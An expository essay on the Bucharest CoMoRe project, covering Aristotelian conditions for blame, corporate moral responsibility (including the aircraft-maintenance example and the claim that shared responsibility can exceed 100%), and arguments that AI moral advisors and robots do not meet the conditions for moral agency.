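# The CoMoRe project: Mihaela Constantinescu and colleagues on the moral responsibility of organizations and AI systems

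## The project, its team and the question it asked

CoMoRe was a moral philosophy research project that ran at the University of Bucharest in 2021 and 2022. The name is short for "Collective moral responsibility: from organizations to artificial systems. Re-assessing the Aristotelian framework". Its question was who is to blame when an AI system that learns from experience does harm its makers could not foresee. Mihaela Constantinescu, the philosopher who led the project, had spent the previous decade on a similar question, whether a corporation itself can be to blame for something or only the people in it. She had approached that question through the conditions under which Aristotle thought it right to praise or blame someone. She and three colleagues then applied the same conditions to machines and the people around them.

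In this debate, moral responsibility means being open to blame or praise for a past action or outcome. It differs from legal liability, because a court can make a firm pay for damage even where nobody did anything wrong. It also differs from the responsibility that comes with a job, such as a lifeguard's responsibility for swimmers before anything has happened to them. A moral agent is an entity that can bear moral responsibility for what it does. A sane adult is a moral agent, a hammer is not, and corporations and learning machines are the disputed cases.

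### The responsibility gap

The worry that nobody may be to blame for what a learning machine does goes back to *The responsibility gap* (2004) by Andreas Matthias, a programmer turned philosopher who worked at the computing centre of the University of Kassel. Matthias starts from the principle that responsibility requires control, which means that a person must know the particular facts surrounding the action and be able to choose freely among alternatives. This makes responsibility clear for ordinary machines, whose manuals specify what they will do. Whoever switches the machine on accepts responsibility for what it does within the specification, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does something else. For example, someone who burns down his house with a candle is to blame for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is to blame.

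Machines that learn upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that films the ground it crosses, stores each image with an estimate of how hard the crossing was, and uses these records to steer. It drives into a hole, though the operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was appropriate and correctly implemented, and that the fatal decision rested on data the vehicle gathered after landing. The same reasoning applies to an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor, and to a robot dog that learns that galloping saves its battery and then runs into a small child. Matthias argues that in such cases nobody has enough control over the machine to assume responsibility for what it did, and that it would be unjust to blame someone anyway. A responsibility gap is a situation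 in which an AI system causes harm and neither the system nor any human seems open to blame for it.

Much of his paper is about engineering. A programmer who writes a program line by line can inspect and correct every line. A neural network stores what it has learned in a matrix of numerical weights that nobody can interpret directly. A reinforcement learning system improves by trial and error while already in use, so its designer has to permit errors as part of the method.

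Matthias grants that accidents without a culprit are nothing new. When a technician on Earth loses a remote-controlled rover in a sandstorm, we blame nobody and society absorbs the loss. He thinks the growing number of such cases is new, together with our unwillingness to give up the machines. The weakest step in his argument seems to be the one from "the maker could not predict this error" to "the maker had no control". The elevator company can know that its elevators will sometimes strand somebody, even though it cannot know that one will strand this executive on this morning. Matthias replies in a footnote that a statistical fact about elevators is no guarantee against errors and so does not help to settle responsibility. That seems too quick, because people often answer for risks they knowingly took. He allows that the company might be to blame for selling such elevators without advertising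 the dangers, but he sets this aside as a separate point.

Few people read the paper at first. The Irish Times (2023) quotes the philosopher John Danaher calling it "an obscure article in an obscure journal", and reports that it now generates lively debate. The journal was *Ethics and Information Technology*, where the Bucharest team published its prize-winning paper seventeen years later.

### The grant, the team and the papers

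Constantinescu completed her doctorate at Bucharest in 2013 with a thesis called "The Moral Responsibility of Organizations". Her supervisor was Valentin Mureșan, the founder of the university's Research Center in Applied Ethics. She did part of the research at the Rotterdam School of Management, where she worked with the business ethicist Muel Kaptein, later her regular co-author. In *Attributions of moral responsibility*, Constantinescu (2013) argued that corporations can meet Aristotle's conditions as "secondary moral agents" through their internal practices. In 2015 she and Kaptein added the idea of mutually enhancing responsibility, in which a corporation's responsibility and that of its members can each increase the other. Throughout this time she worked in public communication at Romania's telecommunications regulator. She became a lecturer in philosophy in 2021, the year the project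 began.

UEFISCDI, the Romanian state agency that funds university research, paid for the project. Constantinescu's *Curriculum Vitae* lists an 85,000-euro grant for young research teams, number PN-III-P1-1.1-TE-2019-1765, from a competition in which 23% of applicants succeeded. Her three colleagues also belonged to the Research Center in Applied Ethics. Constantin Vică taught at the Faculty of Philosophy, and Cristina Voinea and Radu Uszkai taught at the Bucharest University of Economic Studies.

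The team held two public workshops called "Responsibility Matters". According to the programme in the University of Bucharest's *Responsibility Matters Workshop Series* (2021), the first took place online on 21 October 2021, with Roger Crisp and Julian Savulescu of Oxford as keynote speakers and Andreas Theodorou of Umeå University and Emilian Mihailov of Bucharest as guests. Crisp had translated the edition of the *Nicomachean Ethics* that the team cites, and Savulescu had proposed the kind of AI moral advisor that Constantinescu and Uszkai spoke about that evening.

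The University of Bucharest's *Responsible Robotics* (2022) gives the programme of the second workshop, held on 10 November 2022 in Bucharest and online. Sven Nyholm of Utrecht University and Marinos Koutsomichalis of the Cyprus University of Technology gave the keynotes, and Mihály Héder of Budapest and Cornel Moraru of the Bucharest National University of Arts were the guests. Héder gave his talk a title at odds with the hosts' approach, "Epistemology helps more than Ethics at responsible AI design". Roots of Responsibility's listing, also titled *Responsible Robotics*, wrongly dates the event to 2023 at the top of the page and 2024 further down. ISPR's *Responsible Robotics* (2022), a call for participation from before the event, has the right year.

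Five journal articles by Constantinescu and her co-authors date from the two years of the grant:

- Constantinescu, Voinea and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding responsibility in Responsible AI*, argue that Aristotle's dianoetic virtues (the virtues of intellect, as distinct from those of character) and the context of action help to settle who is responsible for what an AI system does.
- *Virtue and virtuousness in organizations* (2021), which she wrote with Kaptein, offers guidelines for ascribing moral responsibility to organizations and to the individuals in them.
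- *Blame It on the AI?* (2022), by all four members of the team, sets out the Moral Responsibility Test, an ordered set of four conditions, and finds that artificial moral advisors fail it.
- *Can robotic AI systems be virtuous and why does this matter?* (2022), which she wrote with Crisp, takes up the question in its title.
- Constantinescu, Uszkai and colleagues (2022), in *Children-Robot Friendship, Moral Agency, and Aristotelian Virtue Development*, hold that a robot cannot be a friend in Aristotle's full sense but can still help a child to exercise virtues.

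These papers are not all tied to the grant in the same way. *Blame It on the AI?* carries the grant number in its funding note. The team itself linked the paper on Responsible AI to the grant in *De câțiva ani am construit, la Centrul de Cercetare în Etică Aplicată*, a University of Bucharest interview with all four members. The paper on children and robots has the same four authors, and Voinea and Vică had spoken on robot friendship at the first workshop. The article with Kaptein continues older work, since Constantinescu held a fellowship on the same subject, virtue ethics and responsibility in organizations, in 2019 and 2020. Two papers from 2025, one on large language models in organizations and one on AI avatars, came after the project had ended. By then Constantinescu was leading a much larger European project on avatars, with 1.5 million euros for 2024 to 2028. CORDIS's *Avatar agency*,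 a page in the EU's research database, lists under that project an article Voinea and Vică co-wrote in 2024 on paternalistic AI in the care of older people.

UEFISCDI gave the finished project the grade "Excelent". The Senate of the University of Bucharest named the paper on Responsible AI the most prestigious humanities article of 2022 and also awarded it the Grand Prize. Constantinescu said in the interview that the Grand Prize had never before gone to the humanities.

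In the same interview she summed up the project's result, which was that present and near-future AI systems do not meet the conditions for moral agency, so responsibility for what they do falls first on the people who adopt them and act on their decisions. That responsibility is also strongly collective, with organizations at the centre of a network of people and institutions. Vică wrote more bluntly, in a piece for SEFI, the European society for engineering education, that responsibility "remains a purely human affair". The two conclusions differ slightly. If a corporation is a moral agent in its own right, as Constantinescu had argued since 2013, then responsibility already extends beyond individual human beings, and the case against moral agency in machines has to rest on something that corporations have and machines lack.

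### Aristotle's conditions for blame

Aristotle opens Book III of the *Nicomachean Ethics* by remarking that we praise and blame people for what they do voluntarily, but pardon and sometimes pity them for what they do involuntarily. He then works out what voluntary action is by asking what makes an action involuntary. The CoMoRe team finds three answers in the text: force, ignorance and compulsion.

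An action happens by force when its origin lies outside the person, who contributes nothing to it. Aristotle's example is someone carried off by a wind, or by men who have him in their power. The team changes this to a ship that the wind drives along with its crew. Aristotle's sentence has no ship, but the point is the same, since the crew did not bring about the movement. The team also gives the more modern example of a driver whose car goes out of control because of a manufacturing fault. W. D. Ross's translation has "compulsion" here, while Crisp's, in *Book III*, has "by force". The team follows Crisp and uses "compulsion" only for threats.

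Ignorance excuses when it concerns the particular circumstances: what one is doing, to whom, with what instrument, to what end or in what manner. In Aristotle's example, someone gives a man a drink to save him, and the drink kills him. In the team's version, the drink is meant to quench the man's thirst, and the giver does not know that it contains poison. Aristotle adds that the person must be pained by what happened and regret it. Someone who feels no regret has acted "not voluntarily", which he distinguishes from acting involuntarily. He also holds that ignorance of what one ought to do is no excuse, since we blame people for it.

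A few pages later, Aristotle adds a further limit that matters for the responsibility gap. Lawgivers, he observes, punish people for ignorance itself when they are responsible for being ignorant. They double the penalty for an offender who was drunk, because he could have avoided getting drunk, and they punish those who failed to find something out through carelessness. In Book 5 of the same work, Aristotle distinguishes a misfortune, where the harm goes against reasonable expectation, from a mistake, where it does not. Matthias's elevator company may be blameless for not knowing about the particular failure, but Aristotle's framework also lets us ask whether it took reasonable care to learn what kinds of failure to expect.

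Compulsion is the hardest of the three. In Aristotle's example, a tyrant holds a man's parents and children and will kill them unless the man does something shameful. The man moves his own limbs and knows what he is doing. Aristotle calls such actions "mixed" and compares them to throwing cargo overboard in a storm. Nobody would choose to do this for its own sake, but any sensible person would do it to save himself and the crew. Aristotle says that mixed actions are more like voluntary ones. We sometimes praise people for them and sometimes blame them, and we pardon them when the pressure was more than human nature could bear. But he thinks a person should die rather than do certain things, and he finds it absurd that a character in Euripides pleads compulsion for killing his mother.

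The team nonetheless counts freedom from compulsion among the conditions of voluntary action, but holds that compulsion excuses an agent only if they take no pleasure in the act, could not humanly have resisted, and do less harm by acting than by refusing. Book III alone gives this reading rather weak support. Book V supports it better, because there Aristotle lists what a person does under compulsion among involuntary actions, and says that someone who returns a deposit unwillingly and out of fear acts justly only by accident.

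Aristotle adds choice, *prohairesis*, to voluntariness. The team renders the term as deliberation. Choice is narrower than voluntariness, since children and animals act voluntarily but do not choose, and neither does an adult who acts on the spur of the moment. To choose is to desire something in one's own power after deliberating about it, and this deliberation is about means. A doctor deliberates about how to heal, not whether to.

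On Constantinescu's reading, voluntariness and deliberation are each necessary for moral responsibility but sufficient only together. If voluntariness were enough, we would have to blame a toddler who pulls the cat's tail as we blame an adult, because he starts the movement himself, sees the cat and acts under no threat. We would also have to blame the cat when it scratches. Deliberation is not enough either. The man who hands over the fatal drink may have thought carefully about how to help, and his reasoning was sound, but he did not know the drink would kill. When an action is both voluntary and deliberate, it began in the agent, who knew the circumstances, was not coerced and had weighed what to do, so none of Aristotle's excuses applies. The team later turned these four conditions into its Moral Responsibility Test.

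Book V poses a problem for the claim that deliberation is necessary. Aristotle discusses people there who do harm knowingly but without deliberation, for instance in anger. He says that they act unjustly, but that they are not unjust people, because they did not deliberate. He also says that we blame an unjust action when it is voluntary. So voluntariness seems to be enough for blaming the act, while deliberation matters for judging the person's character. The team notes that scholars disagree here, with Sarah Broadie taking voluntariness alone to be necessary and others counting deliberation as part of it.

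A weaker condition avoids the problem by requiring only that an agent be able to deliberate, not that it deliberate before each act. In Aristotle's view, children and animals do not choose, because they lack the reasoning that choice involves. The angry adult has this reasoning but did not use it, so we can blame him and still excuse the toddler. Requiring actual deliberation would excuse the angry man too, which contradicts Book V. The weaker condition is also enough for the team's question about machines, which is whether an AI system can deliberate at all.

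## How a corporation and its members can both be fully responsible

Business ethicists have argued since the 1970s about whether a corporation can be to blame for anything. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility*, individualists hold that only individual human beings can bear moral responsibility, while collectivists hold that a group such as a corporation can bear it independently of its members.

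Among the collectivists, Peter French argued that corporations are full moral persons, while Patricia Werhane gave them the lower status of "collective secondary agents". Both held that we sometimes cannot, even in principle, pass a corporation's responsibility on to the individuals involved, a claim that Garrett (1989) examined. Among the individualists, Christopher McMahon thought that we can always reduce a corporation's responsibility to that of its members. Manuel Velasquez went further and denied that corporations act in the sense that matters for moral responsibility. For him, an act belongs to whoever formed the intention and carried it out by moving a body under their direct control. A company has no such body, so on his view, when it dumps waste in a river, the act belongs to the people who planned the dumping and opened the valves.

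Velasquez added in *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility* (2003) that a core argument for a separate corporate agent rests on an elementary mistake connected with the fallacy of division, the error of assuming that whatever is true of a whole is true of its parts. For example, a crowd can surround a building although no individual in the crowd does, but it does not follow that something other than those people is surrounding it.

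Constantinescu brought Aristotle into this dispute by arguing in 2013 that corporations can meet his conditions for blame. Some of these conditions seem manageable. A company keeps records, so in a sense it knows the circumstances, and its board weighs options before choosing one. It is harder for a company to meet the condition that the action must begin in the agent. Aristotle explains this condition by saying that the person moves his own limbs, which is close to what Velasquez demands.

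In *Mutually Enhancing Responsibility* (2014, in print 2015), Constantinescu and Kaptein side with the collectivists without trying to settle the debate. They argue that a corporation is responsible for what its practices lead to because it can change them. The formal practices are the written tasks, rules and procedures that make up the corporate structure, and the informal ones are the expectations, norms and values that make up the corporate culture. Constantinescu and Kaptein also cite Werhane's practical argument that if we punish only individuals, the practices will continue without them.

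This partly answers Velasquez, since a practice may have begun with no particular employee and may outlast all of them. But people still have to make any change, so an individualist can blame those who could have changed a bad practice and did not. Some organizations also lack the power to change their practices. A subsidiary whose parent company writes all its procedures may be unable to alter them, and by this argument it would not be responsible for them.

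### The aircraft-maintenance company

Constantinescu and Kaptein use an imagined aircraft-maintenance company to show how a company and its employees can both be to blame. In their first version, a plane has an accident because a small, overused component came loose and broke others. The company's written procedures required a mechanic, Mr Jones, to replace the component at the last inspection, and two inspectors, Mr Andersen and Mr Thompson, to check and double-check the work. So far, all the blame seems to fall on the employees.

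Then the investigators discover that hardly anyone follows the procedures strictly. Everybody in maintenance knows that the company wants to use as little time, staff and material as possible, though nobody has written this down. Employees do not report late replacements because they are common practice, and the company rarely investigates them because that would also take time.

In the second version, severe weather forces a pilot to rely on a component that pilots do not normally use. The plane lands safely, and an investigation finds that the component was almost new. According to the manual, the old one could have stayed in place for another six months, but it might have failed under the strain. Jones had replaced it early to be safe, although it showed no alarming signs of wear. He had explained his reasons to Andersen and Thompson, who agreed, and several people above them had approved.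 The company's culture encourages this. Employees must take full responsibility for what they do and cannot use an undemanding manual as an excuse, and the company supports those who contribute their own ideas.

Constantinescu and Kaptein blame both the employees and the company for the accident, and praise both for the safe landing. The employees acted, and the company's culture encouraged them to act as they did.

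### Why the total can exceed 100%

The two authors think that most philosophers who blame a corporation together with its members take a summative approach, in which the agents divide 100% of the responsibility for an outcome, so more for one means less for another. For example, Robert Card holds that an organization keeps "a modicum of moral responsibility" because its policies shape its employees' options.

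Constantinescu and Kaptein assess each agent separately, on a scale from 0 to 100%. In their example, a corporation is 70% responsible for an outcome, one employee is 80% responsible and another is 40% responsible, which adds up to 190%. On the summative approach, if the corporation were 70% responsible, the two employees would share the remaining 30%. An agent may also be less than 100% responsible because it has an excuse, such as pressure, lack of intention or ignorance of the circumstances.

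They seem right to reject the fixed total. Suppose that either inspector could have grounded the plane, and that both signed the form without looking at the component. If Andersen had been the only inspector, we would have blamed him fully for signing carelessly. Thompson's carelessness does not seem to make Andersen any less to blame. A fixed total may seem natural because compensation has one. If a court awards the victims ten million euros, the defendants' payments have to add up to ten million, but the court is then dividing money rather than blame.

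Their empirical support is thinner. They cite an experiment by Teigen and Brun, whose participants judged groups of three or four people doing a joint task and gave them more than 100% of the responsibility in total. None of the groups included a corporation. The paper's title also describes responsibility as "divisible by two, but not by three or four", which suggests that the result may not apply to one company and one employee.

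Their requirement for full responsibility is also too narrow. They hold that the size of an agent's causal contribution does not matter, as long as the agent contributed "in view of bringing about that outcome". Read literally, this means no one in the accident case would be fully responsible, since Jones and the company were trying to save time and money, not to damage a plane. The requirement has to cover people who knowingly risk the harm as well as people who aim at it.

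### How the company and its employees reinforce each other

So far this shows only that a company and its employees can be highly responsible at the same time. Constantinescu and Kaptein set two conditions that must hold for the responsibility of each to increase that of the other.

The company's culture has to depart from its structure, either for the worse, as when employees ignore the safety procedures, or for the better, as when they do more than the manual requires. The employees also have to act on the culture. If they follow the written rules instead, the authors go back to dividing responsibility. If Jones had left the old component in place because the manual allowed it, although he thought the manual was wrong, and the plane had crashed, he and the company would each have borne a proportionate part of the blame.

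The job, or corporate function, links the company and the employee. The company creates the post of inspector and sets its duties. Thompson fills the post, but he does the work the way the people around him expect. We judge Thompson by what an inspector ought to do, and the company by how it designed the post and whether its culture allows an inspector to do the work properly.

Given these conditions, what the authors call initializing mechanisms start the process. The culture prompts employees to cut corners, which strengthens the culture. Fostering mechanisms then keep the process going. The company lets the behaviour pass, the employees repeat it and do not report each other, and others copy them. The authors compare this process to the two strands of a rising double helix. The process stops when either side changes its behaviour, for instance when the company begins to punish late replacements.

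The encouragement must also be moderate. If the company had forced Jones to leave the component in place, the authors would divide the responsibility between them, or perhaps blame the company alone.

### Problems with the conditions

It is not clear why culture and structure have to diverge. The authors say that when the two match, the company's role is clearly defined, and individual responsibility "starts where corporate responsibility ends". But their case against the fixed total depended on judging each agent by what that agent did, not on any divergence. If that is the right way to judge people, it is right in every company, so the summative approach is wrong even where culture and structure match.

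A maintenance company might have a manual that tells mechanics to leave dangerously worn components in place, and employees who all think this is normal. Its structure and culture match perfectly, so the company and its employees have only 100% of blame to divide. For a rival with a good manual and the same bad habits, the total could reach 190%. The rival's managers could then lower the total by rewriting the manual to permit what everyone already does, which would surely make things worse. The paper also objects to the summative approach on the practical ground that companies and employees will keep trying to pass the blame to each other, but that objection would apply in full to the most corrupt companies on its own account too.

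Divergence between the manual and the culture may still matter somewhat, as evidence of what people knew. Jones cannot claim he didn't know worn components were dangerous, because the manual's instructions were to replace them. If the instructions had been to leave them in place, he might have had some excuse for believing they were safe. This affects how blameworthy Jones is, but it is no reason to bring back a fixed total of responsibility whenever the manual and the culture agree.

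The other difficulty is that the time pressure on Jones, which is a large part of what makes the company blameworthy, can also excuse him. The authors list "contextual pressure" among the excuses. So if the company puts more pressure on its mechanics, its own blame goes up while theirs may go down. Jones's blame would fall because of his own situation, and would fall just as far if the pressure came from somewhere else, so this is not a return to the summative approach. But it does count against the general claim that the more responsible the corporation is, the more responsible its members become.

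### Whether blame grows with the behaviour

The process that Constantinescu and Kaptein describe is mainly causal. Bad behaviour encourages a bad culture, which encourages more bad behaviour. This is plausible, but an increase in wrongdoing is not the same as an increase in blame for any one wrong. A mechanic who leaves fifty worn parts in place has more to answer for than a mechanic who leaves one, but he may be no more to blame for the part that caused the accident.

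At one point the authors suggest a better reading, that employees become more responsible because their conduct produces similar conduct in others, and the company becomes more responsible because its failure to act lets the conduct continue. Each is then responsible for more things. Jones, for example, is responsible for his own late replacements and, to some extent, for those of the apprentice who learned from him. That seems correct, but the percentages do not measure this, because they give an agent's responsibility for a single outcome.

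Time could also raise the degree of blame for a single outcome. A company that has overlooked late replacements for ten years has had ten years to notice them, and Aristotle allows us to blame such carelessness. He also thinks people are responsible for the character they form through repeated actions, even if they can no longer change it at will. Both points count against the company and its long-serving staff, but much less against a mechanic who joined last month, when nobody around him still treated worn components as a danger. He may understand the risk less well than Jones did at the start, and may find it harder to object, so the growth of the culture seems to reduce his blame.

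### What the authors leave open

Constantinescu and Kaptein acknowledge the most important gap, which is that they offer no way to work out whether an agent is 40% or 80% responsible. The figures in their example are only illustrations. They also do not consider how far a culture must depart from the structure, or what happens when formal rules contradict each other. They leave out the teams and departments inside a company, and the industry and society around it. They ask, without answering, whether responsibility could also decrease mutually, to a total below 100%.

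They also have no real-world example. They expect shared wrongdoing to be easy to find, but shared good conduct to be hard to find because people do not usually report it. To find shared wrongdoing, they suggest looking at organizations with too many strict rules and managers who set a poor example, where employees may follow a laxer code of their own to escape the rules. They present this as a hypothesis for others to test.

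### Virtue in people and virtuousness in organizations

Seven years later, Constantinescu and Kaptein (2021) returned to the question of degrees in *Virtue and virtuousness in organizations*. They combined Aristotelian virtue ethics with Positive Organizational Scholarship, a field of management research that uses "virtuousness" for something like virtue in an organization. On their account, certain conditions make it possible for a person to be virtuous, and certain organizational conditions make virtuousness possible. How much blame the person and the organization each deserve depends on how these two sets of conditions interact. Constantinescu and Kaptein used this account to develop practical guidelines for managers, policymakers and industry regulators on assigning degrees of blame to both.

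The change of approach looks like an improvement. In the case of the aircraft company, we would ask what Jones needed in order to act well, and whether the company made this easier or harder for him. A company can make it harder through its manual, its culture or both, so the thoroughly corrupt company no longer needs a separate calculation of responsibility. The approach also allows for cases in which the company's blame increases while its members' blame decreases. For example, a company that keeps its mechanics ignorant of a danger becomes more blameworthy and gives them an excuse.

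The idea of virtue in an organization has critics. In *Group Virtues: No Great Leap Forward with Collectivism*, Cordell (2016) examines the view that groups themselves can have virtues and vices, and finds it no great advance. Aristotle's account of virtue gives grounds for doubt, because a virtuous person, on this account, acts from a settled character and takes pleasure in acting well, and a company doesn't feel pleasure. Constantinescu and Kaptein speak of virtuousness instead of virtue, so they don't have to claim that a company feels pleasure. But the more virtuousness differs from virtue, the less obvious it is that an organization without it deserves blame in the sense in which a person does.

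An individualist can also accept nearly everything in the two-level account and still deny that the organization is to blame. On this view, the organizational conditions are just circumstances that other people created and in which people act. Moen (2023), in *Against Corporate Responsibility*, supports this position by attacking an influential argument for corporate responsibility from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual opinions into decisions.

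Suppose three managers will replace a component only if it is worn and the new model is safe, and they vote on the two questions separately. The first manager answers yes to both. The second thinks the component is worn but the new model is unsafe. The third thinks the new model is safe but the component is not worn. Each question gets two yes votes out of three, so the company replaces the component, although only one manager believes it should. Collectivists infer that the decision belongs to the company, and that the managers cannot be fully responsible for it.

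Moen replies that group members act strategically. If the second manager foresees the replacement, he can prevent it by voting that the component is not worn. Members therefore control what the group decides and are responsible for what it does. The reply seems strong for a committee of three, but it is weaker for a habit that has spread through a large workforce over many years, where no vote takes place and no single employee can change the result.

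If responsibility has no fixed total, the full responsibility of the managers does not show that the company has none, and Moen's conclusion about the members leaves corporate responsibility possible. But Constantinescu and Kaptein then cannot use the common collectivist argument that some responsibility is left over once every member has taken a share, because there can be no remainder without a fixed total. They have to show directly that a corporation meets the conditions for blame, and for this they can point only to its practices and its ability to change them.

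Mandi Astola's *Collective Responsibility Should be Treated as a Virtue* (2022) starts with groups that lack even that much organization. Traditional accounts of collective responsibility require a group to have joint knowledge, actions and intentions. Astola points out that the groups causing problems are often disorganized and have none of these. She gives climate change and mass surveillance as examples of problems that groups cause. When we cannot establish that such a group is responsible for something, she proposes asking whether it is a responsible or an irresponsible group. Responsibility in this sense is a virtue, and irresponsibility is the corresponding vice. Both articles with Kaptein are instead about responsibility for a past outcome.

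Her proposal could cover cases that theirs cannot. For example, an airline, a maintenance company and a component supplier might each assume that one of the others has tested a new part. They share no culture or management, but it makes sense to call them irresponsible as a group. That judgment does not settle who is to blame for a particular accident, however, because a generally responsible group can make a serious mistake, and an irresponsible one can have nothing to do with the accident. Cordell's doubts also become more pressing, because it is even harder to see how three firms that never spoke to each other can have a vice than how a company with a board and a rulebook can have a virtue. Astola could answer that irresponsibility is only a failure to take care, which requires less of a group than a virtue does. But we criticize a group for such a failure only if it could have taken care,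 and three firms without a joint procedure could have done so only if the people in them had first set one up.

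## Whether an AI system can be morally responsible

In *Blame It on the AI?* (2022), the CoMoRe team applies its Moral Responsibility Test to artificial moral advisors, AI systems that give users personal moral advice. Such advisors were hypothetical at the time. The team imagined a phone app, based on deep learning, that engineers could build in the near future.

### The Moral Responsibility Test

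According to the team, an entity is morally responsible if it meets four conditions:

- Causation: it causes an outcome by acting, or failing to act, in a way that it initiates and controls.
- Freedom: it acts on its own will and intention, without physical or psychological coercion.
- Knowledge: it knows the relevant details of the situation.
- Deliberation: it has the capacity to weigh the moral significance of acting or not acting, relative to a purpose.

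An entity that meets the conditions of causation and freedom is an agent. To be a moral agent, it must also meet the conditions of knowledge and deliberation. The conditions come in this order because something that cannot act cannot act rightly or wrongly. The team thinks people debating AI tend to skip this point and go straight to whether machines have moral knowledge.

The test is a flowchart that checks the conditions one at a time with yes-or-no questions. The team also wrote it as simple code so that an advisor app could guide a user through it. The test can show whether an entity is capable of moral responsibility in general, or whether someone who has that capacity was responsible on a particular occasion. For example, a nurse who gives the wrong drug because somebody switched the labels is a moral agent, but she did not know the labels had been switched, so she is less to blame.

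The yes-or-no format fits awkwardly with the team's view that responsibility comes in degrees. They give no formula for how much of each condition is enough, and recommend using the conditions as rules of thumb. Because they treat responsibility as a matter of degree, they also check all four conditions even when an entity has already failed one. But if a moral agent must first be an agent, an entity that fails the causation condition should be ruled out immediately. Partial responsibility makes much more sense for the nurse than for something that cannot act.

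The deliberation condition avoids the problem of the angry man in Book V because it requires only a capacity to deliberate. But the team then sets a stricter standard by equating an entity that meets the knowledge and deliberation conditions with Aristotle's *phronimos*, the person of practical wisdom, who judges rightly what a situation requires. Most adults fall short of that standard, and we still blame them, because blame requires only that someone can weigh what they are doing, even if they do it badly. Several of the arguments against machine responsibility seem to show only that machines lack practical wisdom.

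### Adam and the moral advisor

The team adapts a case from the philosopher Robert Sparrow. Adam's father, Zack, is in a coma after a car accident. If the doctors do nothing, Zack will die and his organs will save three people. If they intervene, he may live another ten years with a low quality of life. Zack left no instructions, but he called himself a utilitarian and always put other people's interests before his own. Adam doesn't know what to do, so he installs a moral advisor and follows its suggestion.

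The app follows a design by Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu. Its training data come from philosophy and ethics journals, moral experts set some basic limits, and Adam enters his own values. The app then recommends whatever fits his values within those limits.

The team argues that the app does not meet the causation condition because humans began everything that led to the outcome. Adam set the purpose, chose to use the app and gave the doctors his answer. This combines two arguments, one that the app has only the purposes people give it and another that Adam makes the final decision. The second argument proves little, because Adam would also have made the final decision if he had asked a hospital ethicist, and we could still blame the ethicist for careless advice. The team replies that a human advisor can act on purposes of her own, so their case depends on where the app's purposes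 come from.

On freedom, the team compares a voter who chooses a candidate after reading a newspaper article praising him with one who votes for him under threat of death. The team says the app resembles the threatened voter because its training data and its user's preferences limit what it can recommend. The comparison doesn't quite work, because the threat overrides what the voter wants, while on the team's account the app has no wants to override. It lacks a will of its own, which is the same objection the team raises under causation.

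The app fails the knowledge condition because it depends on what Adam tells it. A moral agent needs to know only what it can reasonably know in the circumstances, but the team thinks even this takes personal experience. A human advisor would draw on her own past to ask the right questions about Zack, while the app would ask them only if somebody had set it up to do so.

Finally, the app fails the deliberation criterion because it has no moral experience or personality. The team holds that moral deliberation cannot be reduced to an impersonal algorithm and that AI cannot develop practical wisdom. This argument supports the conclusion that Adam should not trust the app with the decision more strongly than it supports the claim that no such system could weigh moral considerations at all, even badly.

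The team concludes that the app meets none of the four conditions. Given the present and near-future state of deep learning, they expect that more autonomous moral machines will not meet them either. Adam therefore remains fully responsible for his decisions.

An AI advisor may even make its user more responsible. Suppose a researcher uses an advisory app to choose among five lines of experiment, each with different consequences for society. The app sets out the consequences and questions her about them from several ethical standpoints, but leaves the choice to her. She then meets the conditions of knowledge and deliberation more fully than a colleague without the app, so she deserves more blame for a bad choice and more praise for a good one. The team, like Constantinescu and Kaptein, denies that there is a fixed total of responsibility, so hers can increase without reducing anyone else's.

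This seems right about blame as long as the app's information is accurate. If the information is false and she has no reason to doubt it, she is like the man who hands over the poisoned drink, and by the team's own test she is less responsible. The case for extra praise is also doubtful, since we often admire people less for a right answer they reached with help.

Two members of the team later asked how to design an advisor that has the good effect. *Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai 2024) distinguishes two ways of learning from another person. Rahij can tell Sonja that it is raining, and she takes his word for it, or he can point to the window and let her see for herself. Similarly, an "authority machine" tells its user to order the vegan pizza instead of the steak, while an "inspiration machine" asks her why she might choose the pizza. Someone who only follows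 instructions may do the right thing without becoming a better judge of what is right, and may lose the skill of judging, much as people who always navigate by GPS lose their sense of direction.

Landes and colleagues favour a "Socratic" advisor, an idea from the philosophers Lara and Deckers. It supplies facts, asks for reasons and points out contradictions. They reject the design that Adam used because it works from values he already holds and gives him no cause to question them. A Socratic advisor can be useful without any moral understanding of its own. In one of their examples, Rahij makes his usual joke that Sonja has messed up her statistics, which leads her to find a real mistake. But the user has to take the machine seriously enough to think about its output, and not so seriously that she obeys it. Design can encourage this attitude but not guarantee it, since a user may take "are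 you sure?" as an order.

### Behaving virtuously and being virtuous

Constantinescu and Crisp reached a similar conclusion by examining virtue in *Can robotic AI systems be virtuous and why does this matter?*. In the Aristotelian tradition, a virtuous person performs the right actions, with the right feelings and in the right way. Robots fail this standard because they have no feelings, but Constantinescu and Crisp expect defenders of moral machines to object that the standard is too human. They therefore set feelings aside and ask whether a robot can perform the right actions, for the right reasons and in the right circumstances.

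A person might push a child out of the path of a vehicle on purpose, or a rolling stone might knock her clear by chance. A robot might also push her clear, because it is programmed to protect children's lives and has worked out what that requires here. Constantinescu and Crisp think this robot is more like the person than the stone, and they allow for the sake of argument that it acts. But for Aristotle, acting virtuously takes more than doing what a virtuous person would do. It also requires knowledge, choosing the action for its own sake, and a firm character. Constantinescu and Crisp grant that AI may arguably meet the first two conditions now or soon, and deny it only the firm character, which belongs to a whole life. This concession is hard to reconcile with *Blame It on the AI?*, which Constantinescu co-wrote in the same year and in which the AI advisor meets neither the knowledge condition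 nor the deliberation condition.

Acting for the right reasons takes more than calculating correctly. A self-controlled person does the right thing against her inclinations, whereas a virtuous person has no such struggle, because her reasons have become part of who she is. The authors argue that a machine has no such harmony between reasons and inclinations and only computes an answer from its training data. Responding rightly to the circumstances takes practical wisdom, which people acquire by living through particular situations. Engineers have no settled body of moral truths on which to train a machine, so training could at most produce competence without comprehension.

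Constantinescu and Crisp conclude that a robot can behave virtuously but cannot be virtuous, at least with present and near-future technology. They think this matters because people readily attribute feelings and moral understanding to social robots, and may then give them roles that require such understanding. Okamoto's *Clockwork Courage* (2023) defends virtuous robots, starting from the need for internal constraints on machines whose tasks affect human well-being. Constantinescu and Crisp could accept such constraints, because the constraints govern only what a robot does.

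But a lack of virtue does not rule out blame, since we blame cruel people for their cruelty. Constantinescu cannot rule it out for a lack of feelings either, because she holds corporations responsible and they have no feelings.

### If a corporation, why not a machine?

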